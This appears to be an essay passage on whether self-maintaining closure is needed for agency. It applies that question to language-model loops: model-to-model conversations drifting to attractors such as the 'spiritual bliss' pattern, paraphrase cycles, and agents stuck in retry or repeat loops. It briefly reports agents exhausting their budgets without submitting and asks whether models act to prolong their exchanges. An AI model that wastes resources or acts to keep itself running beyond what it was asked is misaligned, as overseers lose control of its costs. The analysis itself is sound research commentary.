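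A closure theorist will answer that the sun lies outside the water cycle, whereas the constraints of an organism maintain one another. Corti replies that this changes only the pattern of causes. If two constraints each help to make the other, then neither would exist without the other, but that is still a statement about what causes what. He argues that reading "exist" as "be produced" or "be maintained" does not help the argument, and that reading it as "be conceivable" yields only a rule about words, like the rule that nobody can be a wife without a spouse.

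He suggests two reasons why the argument seems so persuasive. Readers may be assuming that it is good for living things to exist, which the definitions of closure neither state nor imply. The literature also describes organisms as "doing" things "in order to" survive, which implies purposes, even though the theory officially spells out everything in terms of causes. He thinks Garson's case of panic disorder reveals the same gap between causes and purposes. It seems absurd that a part of the disorder ought to keep the disorder going, and he takes this to show that no "ought" ever followed from the circular causes.

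Barrett, in *The Normative Turn in Enactive Theory*, likewise finds an ambiguity in how enactivists define value and normativity. Making the norms more exact does not close the gap either. Barandiaran (2025), in *Organizational accounts of malfunction*, treats the states in which an organism can survive as a space, and asks in which direction and how fast the organism must change at each point to stay inside it. For example, sugar must be replaced at a certain rate. A part that pushes in the right direction but too slowly is subfunctional, one that fails to push in the right direction is malfunctional, and one that has no effect is nonfunctional. An investigator can use this account to say how badly a kidney is working, but it does not explain why the organism ought to stay inside the space, so Corti's question still applies.

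Corti grants that there are ways around this problem. Theorists could stipulate that a closed system's conditions of existence count as its norms, and defend the stipulation by what it helps to explain. Or they could add a claim about the value of life, though this would somewhat undermine their aim of explaining norms in purely natural terms.

The stipulation may be enough for agency. An account of minimal agency needs a standard of success and failure that doesn't come from an onlooker. Closure supplies a fact that can serve as this standard, which is that certain behaviour keeps this particular system in existence and other behaviour ends it. This fact does not show that anything matters to the system, or that anyone else has a reason to care. But a flame also goes out if its heat stops reaching the wax, so the possibility of ceasing to exist doesn't distinguish bacteria from flames. They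 differ in how they respond when their existence is at risk.

### Closure that regulates itself

Leonardo Bich, one of the theorists who developed closure, now thinks the earlier account left out too much. It treated closure as a stable core that would keep an organism going as long as nothing threatened it, and regulation as an extra capacity for emergencies. In *Biological Organization* (2024), Bich argues that one cannot conceive of closure without regulation. An organism makes its parts, but they do not simply work whenever energy and raw material are available, because the cell constantly controls their activity.

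The cyanobacterium *Synechococcus* lives by photosynthesis and also converts nitrogen from the air into a form it can use. Both activities help to maintain the cell, and the cell makes the enzymes for both. But photosynthesis gives off oxygen, which is toxic to the enzyme that captures nitrogen, and most organisms that do one do not do the other. In *Synechococcus*, an internal clock that follows the cycle of light and dark separates the two in time by switching on different genes by day and by night. A list of the cell's constraints and what makes each one would leave out this timing, without which the constraints would damage one another.

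Bich finds three faults in closure taken by itself. It abstracts away relations that every real organism has, does not explain how the parts work together, and explains little about change, whether in response to difficult conditions or as an embryo grows. He quotes Athel Cornish-Bowden and María Luz Cárdenas, who warn that without regulation an organism risks "collapsing into a mass of unregulated reactions".

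The revision brings the closure theorists close to Bickhard's idea of recursive self-maintenance, but Bich does not think regulation alone is enough either. On his account, the gas boiler that relights its own flame lacks closure, because it does not make its own controls. The loop of three catalysts has closure but lacks regulation, because it only slows down if its ingredients run low. Neither looks much like an agent, which is a reason to treat closure and regulation as separate requirements, even if the two always occur together in cells.

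López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, draw finer lines. They start from a model of a cell that fabricates its own parts and assembles them, and add the fact that the parts act, wear out and get replaced at different speeds. From this they distinguish four properties that other writers tend to run together:

- Autonomy means that a system regenerates its own constraints from within while matter flows through it.
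- Goal-directedness means that its activity is biased towards keeping it viable.
- Agency means that it adjusts its dealings with the environment in advance, using an anticipatory structure of its own.
- Open-endedness means that it can rebuild the very variables, sensors and norms that define what staying viable will be.

In this scheme agency builds on closure, but a closed system need not be an agent. Anticipation, for example, lets a bacterium turn away from falling sugar before it is short of energy. The four properties form a partial order, meaning that some presuppose others but some pairs cannot be ranked. López-Díaz and Gershenson insist that this order is not a sequence of evolutionary stages.

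They criticise both older accounts, arguing that Moreno and Mossio risk treating agency as a primitive property that comes with life. They class Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde with writers who equate agency with robust self-stabilisation, a test so permissive that a flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell could all pass it. The second charge looks unfair, because *Defining Agency* also requires individuality and self-generated norms. Their demand for anticipation is more useful than these criticisms, because experimenters can test whether a system changes course before a shortage reaches it or only afterwards.

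### Agency without self-maintenance

All these writers take the living cell as their model. Many more philosophers start from people and ask what makes it correct to say that someone has beliefs and desires and acts on them, and their answers do not mention self-maintenance.

The best-known account of agency that does not require closure is Daniel Dennett's. One can predict what a thing will do from its physics, from its design, or by taking the intentional stance, which means assuming that it has beliefs and desires and will act rationally on them. A person playing against a chess program can hardly calculate the electrical states of the chip, but can predict its moves fairly well by assuming that it wants to win and knows the rules. Dennett held that if the stance predicts a system's behaviour reliably and richly, the system really has beliefs and desires, in the only sense those words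 have. What the system is made of, who built it and whether it maintains itself matter only through their effects on behaviour.

Christian List and Philip Pettit gave a more structural account in *Group Agency* (2011). An agent, in their sense, has states that represent how things are, states that specify how things should be, and the capacity to act to make things match that specification. A simple robot that finds toppled cylinders on a table and sets them upright fits this definition. They focus on groups, such as companies, courts and committees. Suppose that a committee of three will fund a project only if it is both safe and affordable. Two members think it is safe and two think it is affordable, but only one thinks it is both. If the committee votes on each point and reasons from the results, it will fund a project that most of its members would reject. The committee's judgement is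 therefore more than a tally of its members' conclusions, and predicting what it does requires looking at how the group reasons. On this account, a group agent doesn't have to maintain itself. A public inquiry can be one even though it will dissolve as soon as it has reported.

Some philosophers of AI take the same view. Luciano Floridi calls language-model systems "agency without intelligence", and holds that an agent must be able to perform certain actions and be independent enough to do so without outside control. Barandiaran and Almendros reject this view in *Transforming Agency* (2024) but concede that it fits these systems well. If thinking is drawing inferences from representations of the world, then a model that works out from a weather report that its user should take an umbrella is doing what a person does when they read the forecast without seeing the rain.

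A thought experiment makes the functional view hard to dismiss. Suppose surgeons replace a woman's organs one at a time with manufactured parts. Engineers service the parts, which do not produce or repair one another. Eventually the surgeons replace her neurons too, and throughout she goes on making plans, keeping promises and changing her mind. At some point she stops being a closed system, but it would be strange to say that she then stopped acting and became a device that merely moves. If she is still an agent, agency does not require closure, whatever the reason every agent before her had it.

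The functional view also explains why flames and storms are not agents, without mentioning closure. Simple chemistry predicts everything a flame does, so supposing that it wants wax adds nothing. A forecaster who supposed that a hurricane wanted warm water would predict its track badly, because the surrounding winds carry it over cold water or land just as readily. The contrast between flames and organisms, which closure theorists offer as a reason to think that agency needs closure, is therefore not evidence for their view over the functional one.

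The functional account is weaker for very simple devices. A thermostat represents the temperature, has a target and acts to close the difference. Dennett was willing to say that it has minimal beliefs, which many readers take as an objection to his view. The functional account also leaves open whose goal the system is pursuing. When a thermostat set to 30 °C overheats a nursery, it has done what it was set to do, and the mistake belongs to whoever set it. Closure theorists explain this by saying that nothing goes well or badly for the thermostat.

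### What closure theorists say about machines

In *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?*, Soto and Sonnenschein (2025) give the most restrictive answer. They think that self-maintenance is not enough for agency, even in nature. An agent must also act on its environment to its own benefit, anticipate outcomes, choose among options and be able to fail. They argue that only cells can express minimal agency. In their view, viruses lack it because they need a host cell to do anything, and ecosystems lack it even though they contain many agents.

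On their view, machines show only the agency of the people who made them. An artificial agent could not maintain or reproduce itself or generate its own hardware, and it would be unclear whether to judge its success by its own standards or its maker's. Some of these claims are about present engineering, which could change. They also hold that function in living things is inseparable from the particular materials that carry it out, whereas software can run on any suitable computer. If that is right, no program could be an agent. But this premise goes well beyond closure, whose definitions do not specify a material.

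Barandiaran and Almendros apply the three conditions directly to ChatGPT, and their reasons are more specific.

On individuality, they point out that people and outside equipment keep the system in existence, and that it is hard even to say what the system is. It could be the incoming text, the fixed set of operations that transforms it, or the hardware, which works the same way whatever it computes.

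On normativity, they observe that nothing the model does puts it at risk of falling apart. Its standards come from training, where engineers chose the measure of error that shaped its behaviour. They add that a model can usually identify the mistakes in an earlier answer when asked, but not otherwise. This evidence is now weaker, because models trained to reason at length often correct a step without being asked. But people still chose the standard for these corrections, so the main argument holds.

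Barandiaran and Almendros partly concede asymmetry, the requirement that an agent be a source of its own activity. A bare model only reacts, producing text when prompted and then stopping. But each word it produces becomes part of the input for the next, and the harness of an agent loop extends this with memory files, plans, tools and checks on earlier work. Barandiaran and Almendros accept that such a system moves part of the way towards asymmetry, because it changes the conditions under which it continues. They compare the model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and recovers some control over his life by leaving himself notes. They conclude that, without individuality and norms of its own, it remains an automaton, which carries out complex operations unattended but does not define what it is or what counts as success.

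They do not require metabolism, however. In their view, a person's agency also rests on a web of habits that sustain themselves through use and form an identity the person acts to preserve. No biological need explains why someone who identifies as a philosopher struggles to get a sentence right. Tomczyk, in *I Act Therefore I Live?* (2025), also notes that the three conditions do not mention being alive, and argues that they are better suited than intention-based theories to showing that groups or human–machine systems are autonomous agents. The replaced woman could remain an agent on this version of the theory, since her habits and commitments would still sustain one another.

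But the theory then no longer excludes machines in principle. If a self-sustaining web of habits can supply individuality and norms, a web of files, instructions and routines might too, if it maintained itself by acting. Soto and Sonnenschein would reject that inference. Barandiaran and Almendros can accept it and still deny that any existing language model qualifies, but their denial is then a claim about how those systems work, which evidence could overturn.

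### Staying in being and pursuing a goal

Self-maintenance and goal-directed behaviour can occur separately, as a candle flame and a homing missile show. The flame keeps itself going for hours, but it doesn't steer towards any goal, and if the wax runs out on one side it does not search for more. The missile detects its target, compares its heading with the target's position and turns whenever the target turns. It does this flexibly and well, but it does nothing to refuel or repair itself, or to prolong its flight beyond what the interception needs, and it is destroyed when it succeeds.

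People got many of their goals from evolution and upbringing, so closure theorists who say that the missile's goal is not its own need a better reason than that engineers built it in. A better reason is that the missile has nothing at stake, since it is no worse off if it misses than if it hits. A bacterium, by contrast, dies if it fails to find food, so the standard by which it fails is tied to its existence.

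Moreno and Mossio, in a passage that Corti quotes, define the natural goal of an agent's activity as the maintenance of the whole organisation. This link between goals and self-maintenance is imperfect even among organisms. A worker honeybee that stings a mammal usually leaves its sting behind and dies. A closure theorist can say that stinging serves the colony, but then the bee acts for the sake of something other than the system whose closure made it an agent.

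So evidence of one is not evidence of the other. A process that keeps itself running for weeks may have no goal, and a system that pursues its goal skillfully may do nothing to stay in existence.

### Four questions

The disputes so far come down to facts that one can look for in any candidate, without deciding beforehand whether it is an agent:

1. Does it persist through its own effects once its trigger has gone?
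2. Which of its constraints does it make?
3. Do several different self-made constraints depend on one another?
4. Does it change its own working when its persistence is threatened?

Bickhard's basic notion of self-maintenance depends on question 1, as does his disagreement with those who attribute self-maintenance entirely to external conditions. Question 2 matters to Kauffman, because of his work-constraint cycle, and to Ruiz-Mirazo. Moreno, Mossio and Montévil use question 3 to distinguish organisms from flames. Bickhard, Bich and Barandiaran's group all rely on question 4, which López-Díaz and Gershenson sharpen by asking whether the change comes before the damage. Dennett, List and Pettit need none of the four. They would ask whether the system represents its surroundings and acts to bring about some result, and a system could do both even if the answer to all four questions were no.

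| Question | Candle flame | Hurricane | Cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Persists through its own effects? | Yes, once the match has gone, while wax and air last | Yes, once the first disturbance has grown enough, while the sea is warm | Yes, while food lasts |
| 2. Which constraints does it make? | Its own shape and draught, the wax rim and, with a modern wick, the wick's length | Rotation, eyewall and warm core, which may be one constraint or several | Nearly all of its enzymes, its ribosomes, its membrane and the copies of its DNA |
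| 3. Several that depend on one another? | Only on a very literal reading, and it can lose all but its shape | Disputed; no, if each must outlast a pause in the process it shapes | Yes |
| 4. Changes its working under threat? | No; it shrinks or bends as a direct effect | No; it weakens over cold water and does not avoid it | Yes; it switches genes on and off and, in many species, moves away |

The first row does not distinguish the three. The second and third separate the cell from the others by a wide margin, though there is some argument about the hurricane. The fourth gives the clearest result, because a storm's loss of heat is not a response to that loss, however finely we describe the storm. But the boiler also passes question 4, so a yes there has to be read together with the answer to question 2.

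## Conversations between language models that sustain themselves

When two language models reply to each other, the exchange can settle into a pattern that nobody asked for. In some experiments both models ended up repeating the same phrase, and in others the text turned to gratitude and cosmic unity. These exchanges are a good first case for the four questions because the transcript records every step.

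### How one reply shapes the next

A language model builds a reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes how probable every possible next token is, given all the text so far, and the software picks one, usually with some randomness. Wording, tone and subjects already in the context tend to become more probable. In a conversation between two models, the harness usually adds each reply to the transcript and sends the whole transcript to the other model, so a slight shift in any of these carries over into the next reply.

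A made-up example shows how such a tilt can settle. Suppose messages have a warmth score from 0 to 10, and a model's reply always scores 2 plus 0.8 times the score of the message before it. If two copies of this model start from a message that scores 3, the replies score 4.4, 5.5, 6.4 and so on towards 10. The rule leaves a score of 10 unchanged and moves any other score a fifth of the way to 10, so the replies approach 10 from any other start too.

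Suppose a second model's reply scores 1 plus half the previous score. Two copies of it would settle at 2. When the first model exchanges messages with the second, their replies settle at about 4.7 and 3.3. Both have moved from the scores they reach with copies of themselves, but the first has moved much further because its replies depend more on what it receives. Real replies don't follow a rule based on a single number, but researchers have found that conversations between models do settle and that one model can pull the other further than it is pulled itself.

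### Repetition and two-step cycles

Maiti, Nimmagadda and colleagues (2025), in *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact in a Multi-Agentic Setup*, connected two base models of similar size, Mistral Nemo and Llama 2. Base models are trained to continue text but not to act as assistants. The researchers gave the models no instructions, and each model received only the other's last output of at most 50 tokens. Each of the 50 runs lasted 25 turns, with one reply from each model per turn. Every run began with a different sentence, ten each from Wikipedia, news articles, scientific papers, novels and a chatbot.

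In 35 of the 50 runs, the text became repetitive. One run started from a sentence about train stations at night, moved on to coffee shops and ended in a list of local places the narrator likes to go, such as the library and the bank. The repetition began early in some runs and late in others, but it always lasted until the final turn. The other 15 runs never became repetitive, although some changed subject abruptly or switched to computer code.

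The researchers identified the 35 cases by reading the transcripts, so the count depends partly on their judgement. They also warn that the 50-token limit may have affected the result. Base models are prone to repetition, so the count is weak evidence of how often chatbots would do the same. The experiment does show that a loop can keep up a pattern with almost no memory, since each model received only one message at a time.

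Repeated paraphrasing produces a subtler kind of repetition. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had several models paraphrase a sentence and then repeatedly paraphrase the result, for 15 rounds in total. They used 1,000 English sentences and a smaller Chinese set. Each paraphrase tended to resemble the one from two rounds earlier, rather than moving further and further from the original. In one example, successive paraphrases called a parliamentary rule a "safeguard", then a "protection", then a "safeguard" again.

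They measured this with a score,

τ = 1 − average of d(Tᵢ, Tᵢ₋₂),

where Tᵢ is the text after round i and d is the edit distance between two texts, scaled to run from 0 for identical texts to 1. A score of 1 would mean that the text returned exactly to its earlier form every second round. For English sentences, Llama 3 70B scored 0.60 and Qwen2.5 7B scored 0.86.

The cycle continued when four models took turns, when each round used one of four prompts picked at random, and when the models chose tokens more randomly. It also continued when 5 per cent of the text was altered after every round. Replacing words with synonyms lowered the score only from 0.77 to 0.73, while swapping words around lowered it to 0.62. When the prompt included the previous paraphrase as well as the current one, the text cycled through three versions instead of two.

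A selection rule in the harness helped sustain the cycle. In each round the models generated ten candidates and the researchers kept the most probable one, which favours familiar wording. Picking a candidate at random weakened the cycle, and Wang and colleagues recommend this as a remedy.

The prompt can matter even more. In *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, Tacheny (2025) ran two 50-step loops on the same small model, both starting from the same sentence about music connecting people. One prompt asked the model to make the sentence slightly more natural without changing its meaning, and the other asked it to summarise the text and then negate its main idea. Tacheny measured how similar in meaning successive sentences were, using a scale calibrated to human judgements on which 1 means the same. In the rewriting loop, the similarity stayed between 0.82 and 0.95,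 and the text settled at a similarity of about 0.75 to the original sentence. In the negation loop, the similarity between successive sentences varied, mostly between 0.2 and 0.6, and the text never settled around one meaning.

Tacheny concludes that the prompt controls the outcome and the model does not. His experiment used two prompts but only one model and one opening sentence, so it supports the claim about the prompt but not the claim about the model. He also saw no cycles, but this does not necessarily conflict with the paraphrasing results. Wang and colleagues compared wording, whereas Tacheny compared meaning, which hardly changes when a text alternates between two versions of one sentence.

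### Where different models end up

In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) studied chatbots that respond to a whole conversation, which are closer to the systems people use. They ran 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics, such as school uniforms and the death penalty, and told one model to support a view and the other to oppose it. In "self-play" both sides were copies of the same model, and in "mixed play" they were different models. Ko and Geiping turned each reply into a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning and style, subtracted the average for its topic, and compared the resulting lists for the final replies.

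In self-play, the debates started in much the same region and then separated by model. The separation was similar when both sides had a neutral role, so the assigned disagreement did not cause it. Ko and Geiping also repeated some debates with three random seeds, and the repeats ended in similar places.

Their main measure of separation is weaker evidence than it looks. For each model they took the average squared distance between its final replies and those of the nearest other model, and divided this by the spread of its own replies, meaning their average squared distance from their own centre. The scores for eight models ran from 1.50 for Nemotron to 4.08 for Gemini Flash, and Ko and Geiping treat any score above 1 as a sign that a model has its own region. But the score cannot fall below 1. For two models A and B it works out as

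S(A) = 1 + (spread of B + squared distance between the two centres) / spread of A.

Two models with the same centre and the same spread would therefore both score 2, and four of the eight scored less than that. The paper's appendix gives a more informative ratio, which compares the distance between the models' centres with the spread of each model's own replies. It was above 2 for Gemini Flash, Qwen 3.5 and GPT-4o mini, and below 1 for the other five. The evidence for a distinct region is good for those three models and less clear for the rest.

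"Attractor" is also a loose word for these regions. For five of the eight models, the final replies on different topics were further apart than the first replies. Conversations with the same model did not all reach the same ending. They seem to have kept their topics while taking on that model's manner, which fits Ko and Geiping's description of the regions as broad.

In mixed play, a model's final replies depend partly on its partner. Across 17 pairs, the two models' final replies were on average 23.6 per cent closer together than the replies each produced in self-play. GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano ended up 68 per cent closer, while Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash ended up very slightly further apart. Ko and Geiping also measured each model's movement on a scale where 0 means it finished where it would have in self-play and 1 means it finished where its partner would have. GPT-4.1 nano averaged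 0.665 and Claude Haiku 0.266. Haiku's replies often commented on the conversation itself, and its partners' replies began to do the same.

Moving towards the partner explains only part of where the debates ended. The final replies also moved sideways, by around 0.8 of the distance between the two self-play endings, though some of that is probably ordinary variation between runs. Still, the unequal pull is evidence that one model's text changes where the other ends up.

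### The "spiritual bliss" pattern

The best-known case is in the AI company Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on how the company tested the model. Researchers had two copies of the model talk to each other after minimal prompts, such as telling them they had complete freedom. In 90 to 100 per cent of the conversations, the replies soon turned to consciousness and the nature of the models' own existence, then to elaborate mutual thanks and spiritual or poetic language. By the thirtieth turn, most conversations were about cosmic unity or collective consciousness, often with Sanskrit words, emoji or blank space.

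Anthropic counted words in 200 of these conversations, each 30 turns long. "Consciousness" appeared in every one, about 96 times on average. One transcript contained the same spiral emoji 2,725 times. Ko and Geiping cite the 90 per cent figure for the whole progression, but the system card gives it only for the philosophical opening and reports the spiritual ending in "most" conversations.

The pattern also appeared in automated alignment tests that gave the model specific tasks or roles, some of them harmful. About 13 per cent of these interactions reached this state within 50 turns. Luisa Rodriguez, introducing an interview with Kyle Fish, who worked on the study, writes that the pattern appeared even in conversations that began with hostility. The name "spiritual bliss" describes what the model wrote, and Anthropic says it does not know whether such expressions have any connection to experience.

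Other Claude models settle on other subjects. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a page in an unofficial wiki on Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, covers 200 conversations per model. The most common topic was consciousness for Claude Sonnet 4 (about 72 per cent of conversations), the conversation itself for Haiku 4.5 (about half) and uncertainty for Mythos Preview (half). The wiki's *Overview* adds that 55 per cent of the Mythos conversations ended in coherent loops about being unable to conclude. These figures are second-hand, but if they are right, the spiritual ending was specific to particular models and not general to language models.

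The pattern is well documented, but its cause is not. Anthropic says the pattern arose without intentional training. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor*, compares it to games in which an AI repeatedly redraws its own picture and ends with a caricature. In Ko and Geiping's summary of his explanation, each model's reply slightly amplifies the other's positive tendencies, and the effect builds up over many turns.

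The paraphrasing experiments offer some indirect support for amplification. As the rounds went on, each text became easier to predict from the one before it, and vice versa. However, a paraphrase is supposed to resemble its source, so this may not carry over to open conversation. A direct test would be to replace one side's messages with plain ones of the same length and check whether the other side's replies still drift. If they did, the length of the conversation would explain the drift better than amplification does.

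### Is the transcript a constraint or an input?

By Montévil and Mossio's test, the transcript is a constraint on a reply if it affects the reply and generating the reply leaves the transcript unchanged. The transcript clearly affects the reply. The model's calculation uses electricity and processor time but leaves the existing text intact, and the harness adds the new reply at the end. At the scale of a single reply, then, the transcript is a constraint, and earlier replies helped to make it.

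The objection that the transcript changes after every turn applies to the transcript as a whole, not to the messages in it. In a 20-turn debate, the fifth message stays word for word the same while it helps to shape every later one. Each turn adds constraints without altering the old ones, at least until the harness cuts or summarises them to save space. An enzyme is unchanged in a much stronger sense, because it outlasts thousands of reactions.

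The other view is that each message is an input that the loop turns into the next message. Tacheny's notation, aₜ₊₁ = F(aₜ), suggests this, where F is the model together with its prompt, which stay the same, and a is the text, which changes. On this view, a message would resemble a cloud that turns into rain. This suits the paraphrasing loop, whose task is to turn one sentence into another. But a cloud no longer exists once it has rained, whereas the old sentence still does. Even in the experiment by Maiti and colleagues, where each message affected only one reply, the harness saved every message to disk.

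So the transcript passes, though the test is easy for software. Reading a file does not use it up, so any file that changes what a program does would count as a constraint. That alone is no reason to reject the result, because cells also read DNA without using it up.

The transcript even meets the stricter rule that separates cells from flames and hurricanes, which requires a constraint to be a separately made thing that survives a pause. That makes the rule less reliable for identifying organisms. A better test here is the question Mossio and Bich ask about the water cycle, whether the system would still exist if it stopped affecting its constraints.

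### Do the messages maintain one another?

The two-step cycle looks at first like closure. Version X of a sentence shapes the production of version Y, and Y shapes the production of a new copy of X. Each stays intact in the process, so the cycle formally resembles the loop of catalysts that make one another.

In a cell, the circle of dependence connects kinds of molecule, not individual molecules. An enzyme does not depend on the ribosomes that it later helps to make. So X and Y can still form a circle even though a given copy of X never depends on the Y that comes after it.

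The better reply is that X and Y are two wordings of one sentence and do the same job, so either could replace the other, whereas a ribosome cannot replace a membrane. Nothing in the loop needs renewal the way enzymes do, since the first copy of X stays on the disk whether or not a second one appears. The messages produce one another but don't maintain one another, so the answer to the third question is no, even on a generous reading.

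### Flame, water cycle or convection cell

The best case for comparing these loops to flames rests on four similarities. In the experiment by Maiti and colleagues, the opening sentence acts like a match, since the first model receives it only once but the repetition continues after it starts. The repetition continues because a repeated phrase in one output makes the same phrase more probable in the next, much as a flame's heat produces the vapour that burns next. The models and settings were the same in all 50 runs, but 35 became repetitive and 15 did not, just as one candle can be lit while the one beside it is not. The paraphrasing cycle also recovers from small edits, as a flame recovers from a light draught.

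The weaker reading starts from the 15 runs that did not repeat. They lasted 25 turns, as long as the others, because the harness made the next call whatever the last message contained. The repetition therefore did nothing to keep the loop running. Ko and Geiping likewise fixed their debates at 20 turns, and Tacheny fixed his loops at 50 steps. The model's weights, the prompt and the harness determine most of what happens in these loops, as the slope of the ground does in the water cycle, and the conversation changed none of them. If 200 conversations with one model take a similar course, the most likely reason is something they all share, which rules out their transcripts.

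The pattern in the text sustains itself as long as the calls continue, which fits the flame reading. The calls come from outside, which fits the water-cycle reading, but that reading understates the role of the transcript, which shapes each reply in a way that a cloud does not shape the rain.

A conversation between language models resembles convection cells in a heated liquid more closely than it resembles a flame or an organism. The pattern in the conversation absorbs each new reply but doesn't cause the next model call, just as the circulation in the liquid doesn't keep the plate hot. The one difference is that a saved transcript survives a pause, while convection cells disappear when the heating stops.

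| Question | The pattern in the text | The series of calls |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Persists through its own effects? | Yes, in many runs, while calls continue | No; the harness makes each call |
| 2. Which constraints does it make? | The transcript | None of its own; the weights, the prompt and the harness come from outside |
| 3. Several that depend on one another? | No; the messages do the same job and need no upkeep | No |
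| 4. Changes its working under threat? | No evidence of it | No evidence of it |

In most of these experiments, the loop stopped after a preset number of turns. Without that limit, it would run until something else stopped it, such as a person closing the program, the money running out, or the transcript growing longer than the model can take in. If the transcript grew too long and the harness didn't shorten it, the conversation would be blocked by its own output, as the chemical spot was when it curled up among its own waste.

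Anthropic also gave the models a way to end the conversation. The text then affected whether the next call happened, so a conversation could keep itself going if neither model ended it. The conversations stopped after about seven turns on average, usually with thanks and before any spiritual language appeared. The spiritual ending therefore needed a harness that kept making calls. This result also counts against the idea that the models were trying to prolong the exchange.

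It is only a hint about the fourth question, however, because nothing threatened those conversations. No experiment tested whether a pair of models replied differently after being warned that their exchange was about to be cut off. The paraphrasing loop's recovery from edits does not count either, because the same process carried on with slightly different text. The cycle went from two steps to three when the researchers changed the prompt.

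### Personas that people copy

A conversation could also lead to further model calls through people. Suppose a chatbot's replies take on a particular character, and one of them includes a prompt for bringing that character back. If the user posts the prompt online and other people paste it into their own chats, the text has helped cause the calls that produce more text of the same kind, just as a chain letter gets its readers to make more copies. This would be closer to a flame than any of the experiments above, because the output would help secure its own supply of calls.

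To know whether such a chain sustains itself, an investigator would have to count how many further pastings each pasted prompt leads to on average. If the average is below one, the chain dies out, and if it is above one, the chain grows until it runs out of willing people. Similar characters in many people's chats would not show that a prompt had spread, because people who use the same model could meet the same character independently. The Claude conversations, for example, resembled one another although no text passed between them. The investigator would therefore have to compare chats that began with the copied prompt to chats with the same model that began without it.

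Even a successful chain would make only one kind of constraint, the prompt, and would rely on people to carry it. They would do so for their own reasons, such as curiosity or affection for the character, and could stop at any time. The company that runs the model could also end the chain by replacing the model with one that responds differently to the prompt.

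## Retry cycles that feed on their own failures

In a retry loop, whether another call follows depends on the last result, which isn't the case in most conversations between two models. Programmers use the term for two different processes. In a check loop, the harness calls the model again until the output passes some test. In a retry storm, retries overload a service and cause failures that lead to more retries. Both can produce long runs of failures, but one failure helps cause the next only in a retry storm.

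### Loops that run until a check passes

*When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a retry loop in a program called LiteRAG. The program requests a plan from a language model and tries to convert the reply into a form the rest of the program can use. If the conversion fails, it discards the error and requests another plan. It also requests another if a later step rejects the plan. Nothing limits the number of attempts, the time or the cost.

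A failed attempt of this kind leaves nothing behind that could affect the next one. If the model returns a usable plan nine times in ten, each attempt has a one in ten chance of failing, and five failures in a row should happen about once in 100,000 runs. If the model can't produce a usable plan at all, the loop runs until somebody stops it, but the thousandth attempt fails for the same reason as the first. A line in the program causes each new attempt, and the attempts do nothing to maintain that line.

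Hou and colleagues built a tool that searches a program's code for loops like this without running it. In 6,549 projects that use language-model agents, they confirmed 68 loops with no effective limit, 17 of them retry loops, in 47 projects. The search shows that these loops could run indefinitely, but it doesn't measure how often they did.

Some check loops change the conditions for the next attempt. In an assistant published by the chip company NVIDIA, the program responds to an empty reply by adding a message asking for "a real output" and calling the model again. Each failure therefore lengthens the text the model receives. If the text grew too long for the model to process, earlier failures would have caused later ones, though the program would still be making the calls.

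Most harnesses limit how long an agent can keep running. In one set-up described in *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026), a turn ends after 120 commands, five dollars, 40 minutes or three malformed replies in a row. The harness also shows the model how many commands it has used, because otherwise agents tended to use the whole budget exploring and submit nothing. The count is meant to make the model finish in time, which would end the run sooner.

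### Agents that repeat themselves

A model can also get stuck when the harness has no retry rule. *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to count groups of online servers on a grid. The agent searched three times for an unvisited server without marking the one it found as visited, so each search returned the same coordinates. The paper counts a run as looping if the agent repeated an earlier tool call exactly and got the same result, even once.

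Qwen3-8B, a small open model, looped in 29.0 per cent of runs when it could see its full history. When the harness summarised older material once the history passed 4,096 tokens, this rose to 57.3 per cent. That limit is tiny for current models, and a single repeat doesn't mean that an agent is permanently stuck. But under summarisation, Qwen3-8B's looping runs used an average of 10.5 more actions and about 11,000 more tokens than its other runs. Looping was also linked with failure in larger models. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed in 48 per cent of looping runs, compared with 12 per cent of the rest.

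Chen and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B was less likely to repeat its latest completed call when its history included a record of that call. They took 300 histories that stopped just before the model's next action, and made a second version of each without that record. The model repeated the call in 3.3 per cent of samples with the record and 48.8 per cent without it. If these loops fed themselves, the record should have made the same call more likely, as a repeated phrase did in the base models' conversations. The test covers only the latest call, so a long run of identical calls might still have a different effect.

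Summaries could also sustain a loop. Repeated calls lengthen the history, so the harness summarises it sooner, which may remove more records and lead to more repeats. Looping runs are longer, which fits this idea, but a simpler explanation is that hard tasks produce both long runs and repeats. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026), a study of data-analysis agents, supports the simpler explanation. GPT-5.5 looped in 22 per cent of runs on tasks of one to three steps and in 70 per cent on tasks of eleven or more. The length of an ordinary run on the same task predicted looping well, whereas the agent's habits predicted it no better than chance.

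Chen and colleagues also tried a harness that returned the earlier result of a repeated call instead of running it again. Qwen3-8B still proposed a repeat in 71.3 per cent of tasks, about as often as without the block. Training the model to prefer the action that had eventually broken each loop was more effective, reducing its loop rate under summarisation to 6.1 per cent. Its task completion rate rose only from 25.1 to 25.9 per cent, which suggests that the repeats wasted effort but seldom caused its failures. The same training raised the success rates of two larger Qwen models by about seven percentage points.

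Other studies use stricter definitions or measure different effects. In tests in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one model made the same call at least three times in a row in 12.4 per cent of samples, and another did so in 28.9 per cent. On a single software task, *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) found that the median failed run used 181,806 input tokens, compared with 81,510 for the median completed run. Many failed agents keep working without repeating themselves exactly. According to *Failure as a Process* (2026), agents repaired the wrong problem in 24 per cent of failed runs, and those runs accounted for 39 per cent of the wasted work.

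Some kinds of loop have become rarer. *RepoLaunch* (2026) found that under 4 per cent of recent models' failures involved a coding agent unable to get past a bad edit, compared with 23.4 per cent for GPT-4 in earlier research on a different set of tasks. Retrying is not always a bad sign. *AgentLens* (2026) found blind retries slightly more often in successful coding runs than in failed ones, because the successful runs were longer.

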